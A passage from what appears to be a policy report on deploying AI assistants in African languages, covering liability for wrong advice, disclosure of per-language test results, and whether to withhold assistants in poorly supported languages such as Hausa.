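Liability is also unsettled. *'Who Is Accountable When They Cause Harm'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a professor argued at a summit in Ghana in September 2026 that African states must establish who is responsible when AI damages an election. Establishing responsibility is difficult. If GovGuide told Igbo speakers to bring the wrong document to a government office, for example, the fault could lie with Meta's model, Publica AI's software or the ministry's information. A contract can settle responsibility in advance by naming who tests each language, who corrects errors and who can switch the service off.

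As with platforms, the safest kind of law would require large developers to disclose their test results for a country's main languages. Nigeria alone has less leverage than the EU, so developers would find a common requirement across African Union members harder to ignore. The duty should depend on the number of users, because otherwise it would burden a five-person start-up in Nairobi more than OpenAI.

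Any ministry that buys an assistant can require results for each language in the contract, so governments don't need to wait for a law.

### Withholding a language

The most drastic choice is to withhold the assistant in a language until it is safe to use in that language. A developer would have to detect the language and refuse to answer. Removing Yoruba from a menu, for example, would not be enough. Google's *Change Gemini's language* explains that Gemini replies in any supported language a user types, whatever the menu setting, and Claude works much the same way.

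Refusing prompts in an African language would often go wrong, because language detection makes mistakes, as Meta's did with the Igbo video, and many people mix languages within a sentence. Some of the users who were refused might switch to English if they could, but others would use a weaker model with fewer safeguards. People who speak only Hausa would lose the most, even though they had no part in the misuse that the company feared.

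A complete block is hard to justify on current evidence for a general assistant from a leading developer. The best models understand Yoruba and Swahili well and refuse most harmful requests in them. A company with a bad result in one language can take milder steps, such as sending conversations in that language to its stronger model or switching off bulk messaging until the next version.

The case for withholding is much stronger for small models used in medicine and public services. The small models did poorly enough on the Hausa health test that a clinic using one of them would be giving patients advice it had good reason to distrust. The clinic should not use such a model to advise patients in Hausa, even if it works in English, and should pay for a better model or a nurse who speaks Hausa.
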